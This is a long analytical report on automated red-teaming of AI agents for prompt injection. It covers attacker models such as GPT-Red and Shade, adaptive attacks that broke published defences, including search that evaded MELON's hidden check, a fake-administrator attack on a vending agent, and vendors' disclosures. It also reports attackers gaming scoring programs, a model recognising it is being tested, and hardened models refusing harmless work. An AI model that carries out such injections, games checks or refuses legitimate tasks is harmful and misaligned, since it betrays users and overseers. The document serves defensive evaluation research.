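The defender's reward has to depend partly on completing the user's task, because an agent can defeat any attack by stopping work. If the inbox agent refuses to continue when it sees a suspicious email, the tax documents are safe but the user has no summary. Training that rewarded the defender whenever the attacker failed could produce an agent that refuses to read email. He et al. warn that this can happen even when the reward includes the user's task, because one score for a long series of actions does not identify which action went wrong. Their method assigns credit to individual tokens, to suppress those that follow the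 injection and preserve those that the task needs.

GPT-Red also trains on direct prompt injection. It edits a lower-priority message, and a program checks whether the defender broke a higher-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN. The rewards for this task are often zero-sum.

These programs can be wrong about what counts as a failure. In one case, the defender's instructions banned symbols, so the attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese, and the program scored the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit such ambiguities. The attacker is then rewarded for finding a flaw in the scoring, and a defender trained on many such cases would learn little about security.

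### Why GPT-Red has several opponents

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of techniques an attacker uses, a problem researchers call mode collapse. When one technique works, the training update makes it more common in the next group of candidate attacks, where it succeeds again and becomes more common still. Eventually the attacker hardly tries anything else, so training never shows whether another technique would have worked.

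RL-Hammer and PISmith include measures against mode collapse, such as a bonus for varied wording. But He and colleagues found that the attacker can satisfy these measures by rephrasing sentences or adding unrelated text while still using the same trick. Mode collapse also occurs beyond the small models in their study. When OpenAI trained attackers against a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

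OpenAI's remedy is to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. A technique that beats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker gains by probing each for its weaknesses. The defenders also improve during training, which makes old techniques less rewarding. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when a defender learned to resist its current approach, then recover when the attacker found another.

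To check that the attacks differed, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders, then replayed each successful attack against the other eight. Many failed. This is good evidence that the attacker was adapting to its opponents, though it does not show how many distinct techniques it used.

Other researchers reward variety directly. The PIPETTE method breaks successful attacks into a "dictionary" of reusable components and gives the attacker extra reward for a success that the known components cannot explain. *AutoPI* (2026) uses a taxonomy of injection techniques to guide the search, and treats the number of techniques an attacker can make work as a goal separate from its success rate. Both approaches give the developer something to count besides successful attacks, although the count depends on how the researchers distinguish one technique from another.

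### Shade

Gray Swan's Shade is a commercial product, so a developer can use it without training its own attacker. Anthropic says Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and insights from people, who stay involved as the attacker improves. Gray Swan's *AI Vulnerability Assessment*, the product's documentation, promises continuous testing and reproducible test cases. It does not explain which model writes the attacks or how Gray Swan rewards that model, so outsiders know much less about Shade's design than about GPT-Red's.

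Anthropic used the program Shade to test Opus 5 on coding, with attacks developed on earlier models. For computer use, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the 14 test cases. This approach is more likely to find a weakness that only the new model has, so a low success rate in the computer-use test is stronger evidence of security.

### From a found attack to a fix

OpenAI describes its work on Atlas as a "rapid response loop". When the automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated version of the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI also studies the record of each attack for weaknesses outside the model, such as in its monitoring or the safety instructions the model receives with each task. It can also imitate techniques it sees criminals using and train the agent against them in the same loop.

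A working attack shows the model what went wrong, but some kinds of training also need an example of the right response. In the first of three stages for Gemini 2.5, Google's staff generated varied conversations involving different tools and private data. They then added successful injections to them. They produced many thousands of these injections by having a model adapt the attacks found by the search methods above to new situations.

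In the last stage, Google reran the same conversations with an added warning not to reveal private information. It kept the responses in which the attack failed, and used a separate check to discard any that did not carry out the user's request. It then trained Gemini to give such responses without the warning. Google also used reinforcement learning, which does not need these example responses because the reward indicates which responses were good.

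OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter post about the same work, says the company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers get the improved resistance without access to the attacker. The post says OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors in training with GPT-5.3, while the paper says it began with GPT-5.2.

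Developers also have to keep some attacks out of training to use for testing. OpenAI ran sets of GPT-Red's attacks several times each, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and kept the more successful half for testing. It also held back whole groups of tasks, including all of its agentic coding tasks. Google trained Gemini on attacks that used the email tool and tested it on attacks that used the calendar tool. Holding back a whole tool or type of task is a harder test than splitting a set of attacks, because two attacks from the same run can be rewordings of each other.

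Developers can use the attacks they find to improve detectors as well as models. Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* claims that every vulnerability Shade finds becomes a defence in Cygnal, the company's product for protecting agents while they run. This is a marketing claim, and how well such a defence works depends on how far it generalises beyond the attack that prompted it. A detector also needs harmless examples in its training data so that it learns not to flag genuine requests.

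The way an attacker searches affects what a detector can learn from it. One detector that Google tested flags text whose word sequence is very improbable, with a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless content. It may catch the random tokens that beam search adds, but Shi and colleagues did not expect it to help against attacks in fluent English. A developer that built its detectors only from beam-search attacks could easily miss the kind of attack email a person would write.

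Finally, developers can save successful attacks and replay them on each new version of the agent. Programmers call this a regression test, and it is meant to show whether a change has reintroduced an old vulnerability. It is inexpensive enough to run after every update, including changes to the harness or the agent's standing instructions. But the test is static, and the attacker tuned those attacks to an earlier version. When Google replayed attacks from Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, most of them failed. Shi and colleagues then ran the search again on Gemini 2.5 and concluded that the replay alone would have led them to overestimate its security.

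## What automated attack testing has found and what it misses

Google tested Gemini 2.5 against old attacks, using 1,799 prompts built around five tools that it had left out of the model's security training. The attacks had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues then ran their automated attackers directly on Gemini 2.5. In one scenario, the injection had to make the agent copy a user's passport number into a calendar event that the attacker had created. The best injection succeeded in 94.6% of the test conversations, slightly below the 100% that the same search method reached on Gemini 2.0.

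The security training had helped more in other tests. With the email tool, which the training had covered, that method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. The success rate of beam search, which builds attacks from random tokens, fell from 98.6% to zero with the calendar tool. Across the three methods and two tools, Google reports an average reduction of about 47%. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so the 94.6% is a better guide to the risk to a calendar than the average is.

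Google also tested eight add-on protections for Gemini 2.0, using three attack methods against each. Attacks adapted to the protection did at least as well as attacks developed without it in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some protections give the automated search for attacks misleading feedback without making the model any safer. Testers therefore have reason to run both kinds of attack.

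The most effective protection was a standing warning not to reveal private information, placed after the outside content. Combined with the security training, it cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning might also stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to. It may also work less well against longer attacks than in Google's simple scenarios, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

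### Twelve published defences

Five months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences developed by other people (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Attack success rates near zero had been reported for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

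Some of the 12 defences add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks. Others use a separate detector to screen what the model reads or writes, and the rest rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection.

Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on a static test. An automated search raised the rate to 96%. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, MELON attributes them to the outside content. The search beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without any description of how the defence worked. When given a description, the search produced injections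 that took effect only when the user's real request was present, and the rate rose to 95%.

The next table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The search attack used a language model to rewrite its most promising attempts and could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario.

| Protection added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Users' tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded |
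|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The automated search didn't need much computing power, although Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of it. This weakens the objection that few real attackers have such resources. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 to 46 queries to reach the first success, depending on the protection. Google's attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 each to develop.

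Testing with a fixed attack can make a model look more secure than it is. The AgentDojo template never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without added protection, but the search attack broke the unprotected model in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting, which did almost nothing for Gemini, lowered that to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini more often, but they didn't run one.

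The study also left out designs in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any outside content. In most of the study's scenarios, an attack on such an agent would be certain to fail, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. These designs work only for a limited range of tasks, because an agent that must read an email to find out what to do next can't plan everything in advance. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise attacks, but it doesn't count against fixed limits of the kind the NCSC recommends.

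### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search program attacked the same protected agents in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them.

This compares a crowd with a single run of the automated search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs might have closed the gap.

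OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from an internal copy of the Gray Swan contest in which attacks had to stay hidden from the user, and GPT-Red had not trained on them.

GPT-Red could try out drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting an attack, which accounts for part of its lead. Wallace and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When it had to write a single attack without feedback, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people. It did much better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

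The 13% probably understates what the contestants achieved as a group, since they broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios in the original contest. Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average, which suggests that it is the success rate of a typical human attack. If so, GPT-Red writes far better attacks than the typical contestant, but the test doesn't show that it would find everything a crowd would. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may discover scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

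### Attacks on a working agent

GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. The company Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock.

GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included made-up message details that presented the sender as a trusted administrator.

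This is better evidence of practical danger than a score on a simulated task, though it concerns one agent and a cooperative owner. It also suggests a fix outside the model. If the software around the agent had verified who was an administrator, a false claim in a message should not have worked. OpenAI says it disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the results.

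In another exercise, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. A developer who uses only an ordinary model to attack an agent may therefore find the easy flaws and wrongly take the lack of further successful attacks as evidence that the agent is secure.

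### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's post, attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallace and colleagues report rates of 94.8% and 4.1%.

Across a broad set of direct prompt injections by GPT-Red, only 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4.1% success rate for fake reasoning is about 80 times higher. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, but they show that a low average can coexist with a much higher rate for one difficult class.

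Both results have the same limitation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to withstand GPT-Red and then measured its security with GPT-Red. Any attacker favours certain techniques, and training on its attacks makes the model better at resisting those techniques in particular. If the same attacker then fails, the developer still doesn't know whether an attacker using other techniques would fail too. Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 had the same weakness, because the same three search methods generated both the training attacks and the test attacks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that any protection against other methods is "unquantifiable".

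Wallace and colleagues address the problem with several tests that differ from the training in some respect:

| What was new to GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of attacks, some whole datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | GPT-Red | Model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| The contest's scenarios and goals | GPT-Red, revising its attacks against GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
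| The contest's scenarios and attacks | Human contestants, with their attacks replayed | No attack succeeded |

The results in the first row are by far the weakest that OpenAI reports for the model. They overstate how often an ordinary attack would work, because OpenAI saved strong attacks for this test, and scoring errors can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Even so, GPT-5.6 failed against nearly half of the attacks in the worst category, which a reader who saw only the 0.05% figure would not expect.

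The contest scenarios give good evidence that the model's resistance carries over to new tasks. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI switched off the safeguards outside the model, so a customer's product might resist attacks better. But the attacker was still GPT-Red, so the scenarios didn't test resistance to other attackers. The human-written attacks did, and GPT-5.6 withstood all of them (the software recorded one success because of a scoring error). However, people had written those attacks for older models and couldn't revise them against GPT-5.6.

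None of these three tests included a new attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore has much stronger evidence about how the model handles new situations than about how it handles new attackers.

### What a new attacker can find

An earlier OpenAI experiment on a smaller model included the missing kind of test. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the highest-priority instructions when instructions conflict. During training, a second model, whose weights stayed fixed, wrote the conflicting instructions and revised them after seeing GPT-5 Mini's responses.

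On OpenAI's internal static test of prompt injection, the model went from resisting 44% of attacks to resisting 100%. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the hardened model, on tasks where it had to get the model to break a higher-priority instruction. The attacker's success rate began low and rose steadily during training.

They also hired 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attempts. Each person could earn a share of a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type they broke. People succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% with the hardened version, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the hardened version. The training made the model harder to attack. The 11.7% can't be compared directly with the perfect score on the static test, because the human test used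 direct injections and the static test used indirect ones. But the static test did not reveal that weaknesses of this size remained.

Adaptive tests can also change a developer's view of its safeguards. Guo and colleagues tried an output monitor, a second model that checks each response for violations. In static tests, most of the protections they added to the hardened model helped little and reduced some of its capability, so a developer that ran only those tests might have removed the monitor. But the monitor considerably slowed the newly trained attacker's progress and cut the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

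Researchers outside the large developers can run automated attackers too. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses them on production agents in sandboxes to look for recurring failures. For a model like GPT-5.6, an outside test adds most when the attacker was not used in the model's training and has enough time to learn from its failed attempts.

Even a long and well-designed test cannot prove that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack is stronger evidence of security if the attacker tried hard and would probably have succeeded had a weakness existed. One way to check the attacker's ability is to aim it at a model with known weaknesses. GPT-Red does well on this check, having broken nearly every OpenAI model it faced up to GPT-5.5.

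### Where automated attackers do not look

GPT-Red has had less training on image attacks, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, so its failure to find one of these is weaker evidence that an agent is secure. Brave's screenshot attack on Comet shows that attackers can use images. An attack spread over several messages could establish a false fact in one email and exploit it in the next, and each email might look harmless on its own.

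Automated attackers also stay within the rules of their test. GPT-Red's rules exclude flaws in the harness and its permissions, so it could not have carried out Elad Meged's last attack on Claude Code, which relied on an outside website's download counts.

It is less clear whether automated attackers can invent new techniques. Nasr and colleagues looked through the attacks their search produced and noticed no completely new strategy. GPT-Red discovered the fake-reasoning attack independently, which is more encouraging, but that is one example, and people found the same technique without GPT-Red's computing resources.

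### Whether hardening makes agents less useful

An agent can score well on security by doing less. OpenAI acknowledges this in its post and says it checked general capabilities and refusals of legitimate requests. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but neither the post nor the longer paper gives figures for GPT-5.6's refusals.

Google also reports no noticeable loss of capability from its security training. Its main public evidence is that the hardened Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, which put it level with other leading models. This score shows that the hardened model was good at conversation, but it doesn't measure tool use or compare the model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the training.

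Guo and colleagues published a fuller comparison for GPT-5 Mini. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. The share of conversations in which the model beat OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score designed to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These losses are modest, but users might notice them.

Their experiment also shows how easily a model can score well on security by refusing legitimate requests. Some of the training tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost its reward if it refused them. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average security score rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for not refusing legitimate requests fell from 95% to 83%, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%. If a developer had published only the security scores, the model trained without these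 tasks would have looked better, even though it was worse overall.

Outside researchers have found much larger losses in openly available models hardened with published methods. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that the original models completed between 50.5% and 86.6% of agent tasks, and the hardened versions between 1% and 80.4%. Many of the hardened agents failed at the first step, before reading any outside content. They were also worse at spotting difficult attacks, letting 62% to 73% through, while the original models detected 82.7%.

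A likely cause is that the models learn to recognise superficial features of attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), researchers gave hardened models two harmless tasks in a row. Refusal rates for the second task were often above 50%, and in some cases as high as 90%, although the models could do the same task on its own. Injections usually come after the user's request, so training had apparently taught the models to distrust whatever came later. Adding one word common in attacks raised refusals by 40% to 50%.

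Protections that don't change the model's weights can interfere less with harmless work. *SkillShield* (2026) tested security instructions for coding agents on 731 harmless programming tasks with six models. Instructions written in advance caused refusals in 0.11% to 0.14% of cases on average. Instructions derived from past failures used broader warning signs and caused more refusals, up to an average of 1.49% for one version. The test counted only refusals, so it would have missed an agent that accepted a task and then did it badly.

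The reports of little or no loss come from developers testing their own models, while those of severe loss come from outsiders testing smaller models with research defences. Both may be right, because a large developer can mix security training with a great deal of ordinary training and reward the model for finishing the user's task, which a short period of defensive training doesn't do. Outsiders can't confirm this for GPT-5.6 without a version of the model that lacks the security training.

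*RAISED* (2026) notes that hardened models can leave a task unfinished when completing it depends on guidance in a tool's output. A hardened inbox agent, for example, might not act on a colleague's emailed request to move a meeting. A developer could publish how often its agent completes such requests before and after security training, alongside the share of attacks it resists.

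## What each developer publishes about prompt-injection resistance

A company choosing an AI agent to handle its email can rarely afford to pay contestants to attack it or to train its own automated attacker. The company relies mostly on what the developer publishes with each model, usually a long system card and a short launch post.

### Four developers side by side

The table compares recent flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and uses an older model where only that model's details are available. "Not published" means someone who examined the developer's documents reported the omission. "Not found" means no figure or statement has turned up, though the developer may well have published one. The entries for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 come from a VentureBeat comparison, which is weaker evidence than the developers' own documents.

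| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compared | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Spark |
| Its injection results | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every test reported | Not found | Not found | "Susceptible"; rates not found |
| Surfaces tested | Opus 5: coding, computer use, browsing | GPT-5.5: connected apps only | Gemini 3: not published | Agentic settings; full list not found |
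| Static or adaptive attacker | Opus 5: both | GPT-5.5: static; GPT-5.6: both | Gemini 3: not published | Not found |
| Attempts allowed | Opus 5: 10 per scenario for browsing, 200 for coding | GPT-5.5: one score, no breakdown by attempts | Gemini 3: not published | Not found |
| Result without safeguards | Opus 5, browsing: a success in 11 of 129 scenarios | GPT-5.6, contest scenarios: under 4% of attacks succeeded | Gemini 3: not published | Not found |
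| Result with safeguards | Opus 5, browsing: no success in 129 scenarios | Not found | Gemini 3: not published | Not found |
| Outside testers of injection | Gray Swan | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Live bounty on the model | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5: 0.19% | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Worse result admitted | Opus 5.5 follows malicious instructions more often in at least some circumstances | GPT-5.5 scored below its predecessor, by press accounts | Gemini 2.5: best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in one test | Muse Spark is vulnerable to adaptive attacks |

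Of the developers compared here, Anthropic publishes the most about prompt-injection resistance, but it ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 itself. In its launch post for Opus 5.5, quoted in BusinessToday's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, Anthropic called the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". In the system card of 22 September 2026, it claims only that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported there, and it warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

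No reported injection test got worse, so the evidence for that weakness presumably came from other testing. A developer can therefore publish a full set of good injection scores while knowing of a related problem that the scores don't reflect. Anthropic disclosed this problem, but someone who read only the quoted claim from the launch post would have missed it.

Anthropic also reports that, in coding and computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared. Those requests came from users, so the result doesn't measure prompt injection. It is still somewhat relevant, because an agent that mistakes an attacker's instruction for the user's may still refuse if the action is plainly harmful. Such refusals would do little to protect an inbox, where forwarding a document is an ordinary request.

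Results for a flagship model may not apply to a cheaper one from the same developer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces. Anthropic designed Haiku for quick, repetitive work, so a company might well use it to sort thousands of emails from strangers.

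The word "safeguards" can also mislead a reader who compares cards. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says its evaluations "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. Here the word seems to mean the model's own safety training, because Anthropic is contrasting the released model with a "helpful-only" version. In Anthropic's injection results, the word refers to the probes and classifiers that run outside the model.

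### Where OpenAI, Google and Meta publish their evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI revised the part about alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and listed the revision in a dated change log. It clarified which tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to prompt injection.

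Revisions can add results as well as caveats. TechRepublic reported in August that OpenAI had added prompt-injection results to the card for GPT-5.6. Anyone who read the card only before that update would have missed them.

For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI published much less. According to VentureBeat's comparison, it tested only connectors, which link the model to outside apps such as a mailbox, and used only known attacks. It reported a single score, which press accounts put at 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model. These figures still need to be checked against the system card. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the drop of 3.5 percentage points means that failures rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

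OpenAI published its fullest evidence in a research paper on its automated attacker, GPT-Red, rather than in a system card. Google also published its most detailed results separately. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended testing with more challenging, adaptive attacks, and the paper by Shi and colleagues reported the 94.6% attack success rate against Gemini 2.5. That rate is far higher than the 31.5% that later drew attention to Anthropic.

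But papers of this kind are not tied to releases. VentureBeat found no evaluation of prompt injection in either the model card for the Gemini 3 models or the separate report on Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google does consider the problem serious. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to all browsers with agents, and notes that attackers can plant it in ordinary content such as a user review. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Both work on security at Google, but their accounts are no substitute for a measured rate for the current model.

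Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model, "like many peer models", is susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injection when it works as an agent. Readers can't tell from this statement how often such attacks succeed. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers the next version, has a section of red-team results that gives particular attention to prompt injection in agentic settings. Meta has also promised that such reports will explain where its evaluations fell short.

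Apollo Research tested Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) it had yet observed. A model that recognises a staged attack may resist it for that reason but still follow a similar instruction in a real mailbox, so a low attack success rate for Muse Spark may overstate its resistance to real attacks.

VentureBeat compared Meta's older Llama models, so its entry records no card for a closed Meta model and does not cover Muse Spark. The one public test it listed for Llama was the 97 tasks of AgentDojo. The entry also understates an advantage of Llama. Meta publishes the model's weights, so anyone can test them, as Nasr and colleagues did with a hardened version.

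The table omits Microsoft and Perplexity because it compares documents that accompany models, and much of the evidence about their agents concerns the product built around the model. For example, when PromptArmor attacked Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, it exploited a permission that Microsoft had set. Customers could not have learned about that from a card for the underlying Claude model. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model needs to publish tests of its own product, however good the model's card is.

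### Trend lines that break

Anthropic has changed its set of tests several times within a year. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it reported results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark and from adaptive attacks on separate surfaces. For Opus 4.8, in May, it added the live bounty. For Sonnet 5, it replaced the benchmark's name in the section heading with "External Red Teaming" and kept the bounty. The Opus 5 card, in July, includes tests for coding, computer use and browsing but has no bounty section because the bounty was not ready.

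Each change is reasonable, but together they make it hard to compare results across models. VentureBeat reported that no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. Five months later, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in the coding test of Opus 5. A harder test is a likelier explanation than weaker resistance, because Anthropic lists coding among the surfaces where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8.

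The browser results are even harder to interpret because the attackers changed between tests. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of its automated attacker's attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. In the later test, which used attacks that professional red-teamers had developed, the rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 may be entirely due to better attackers.

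The fall from 31.5% to 0.93% is much easier to interpret because Anthropic ran the same test on both models. If a developer also runs a new test on its previous model, readers get at least one fair comparison.

### Retiring a test that has become too easy

Anthropic's best-documented change is that it retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. In late 2025, the benchmark still separated models well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

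By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement in Anthropic's strongest model. In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's personal summary of that model's card gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for single attempts across 19 scenarios, and close to zero even after 100 attempts.

A test in this condition can no longer rank models reliably. Suppose attacks succeed against one model 0.1% of the time and against another 0.05% of the time, and a developer makes 2,000 attempts on each. The developer should expect about two successes against the first model and one against the second. With counts this small, chance would keep the safer model from coming out ahead about 40% of the time. Scoring errors also matter more, since one wrongly recorded success could double a model's rate. If the developer kept publishing results from the test, customers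 could easily mistake a series of near-zero scores for proof that the problem is solved.

A developer could abuse this reasoning by calling a test obsolete and dropping it whenever its results got worse. Anthropic instead replaced a benchmark on which it was about to get excellent scores, and its best models have higher attack rates on the new one. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, according to The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

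Even when retiring a benchmark is justified, it leaves a gap in the record. Opus 4.8 was tested on both benchmarks, with a rate of 9.6% after 100 attempts on the old one and 5.5% after 15 on the new one. On the new benchmark, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The same proportional drop on the old benchmark would give Opus 5 a rate of about 3.5%. This estimate assumes that the two benchmarks measure the same weaknesses, and checking that would require testing several models on both.

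A developer could also keep running a retired benchmark privately as a regression test, and publish the result only if it rose.

Frequent releases add to the difficulty, because bounty results that arrive a month or two late may apply to a model that many customers have already replaced. Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 after 60 days, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, less than seven weeks after Opus 5.5.

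### The 31.5% headline

VentureBeat's comparison found injection tests on four surfaces for Opus 4.8, on one each for GPT-5.5 and Llama, and on none for Gemini 3. Its headline featured the 31.5% rate at which attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged.

The figure was accurate, and the headline included the important qualification about safeguards. But the developer with the most tests received the worst publicity. Gemini 3 had no published test, so there was no figure for a comparable headline about Google, and the gap appeared only as an entry in a table.

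A developer writing as AgentShield drew the opposite lesson in a response titled *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate. Most Vendors Won't Even Show You a Number.*, which is listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur. AgentShield noted that the original headline had singled out Anthropic's number from a comparison of four companies, and considered the other companies' silence the bigger problem.

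Opus 4.5 had a similar reception. It had the best results in the benchmark that The Decoder covered, but the publication also warned in its headline that the model "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". The warning was fair, since a 63% attack success rate after 100 attempts is alarming however other models perform. Still, Anthropic's executives could reasonably have concluded that coming first in a published test earns a company little praise.

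A developer that publishes more rates is more likely to get a bad headline, even if its agent is no less secure, because journalists tend to pick the worst figure in a document. Suppose that each rate has a 10% chance of being bad enough for a headline. If the rates were independent, a developer that published 12, for different surfaces, numbers of attempts and safeguards, would have about a 72% chance that at least one was bad enough, compared with 10% for a developer that published only one. Real rates are not independent, so the actual increase would be smaller.

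Developers can soften this by publishing a bad figure together with an improvement. In its earlier browser post, Anthropic disclosed that its older safeguards had lowered the attack rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. The same chart showed that its improved safeguards lowered the rate to 1.4%. Customers who had relied on the older safeguards learned how little these helped this model only once Anthropic had better ones to offer.

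### Whether silence is rewarded

Developers could plausibly benefit from not publishing their rates, but an old argument in economics gives a reason to expect the opposite. If customers assumed that an unpublished rate was a bad one, the developer with the lowest rate would publish it to avoid being grouped with the others. The next best developer would then look worse than it was, so it would publish too. Eventually only the developer with the highest rate would stay silent, and customers would infer that its rate was the worst.

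This process depends on customers noticing when a developer publishes nothing and being able to compare the published figures. Neither condition holds well for prompt injection. Many buyers don't know that developers could provide an injection rate. Buyers also can't rank a rate for connectors under known attacks against a rate for browsers under adaptive ones, so the second-best developer gains little by publishing.

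A developer's results can still become public when it doesn't publish them itself. The published results of Gray Swan's 2026 contest include a rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of the 13 models, and the article about Opus 4.5 includes rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. If a developer publishes nothing, the only public figures for its models may come from a rival's benchmark results, with no chance for the developer to add context.

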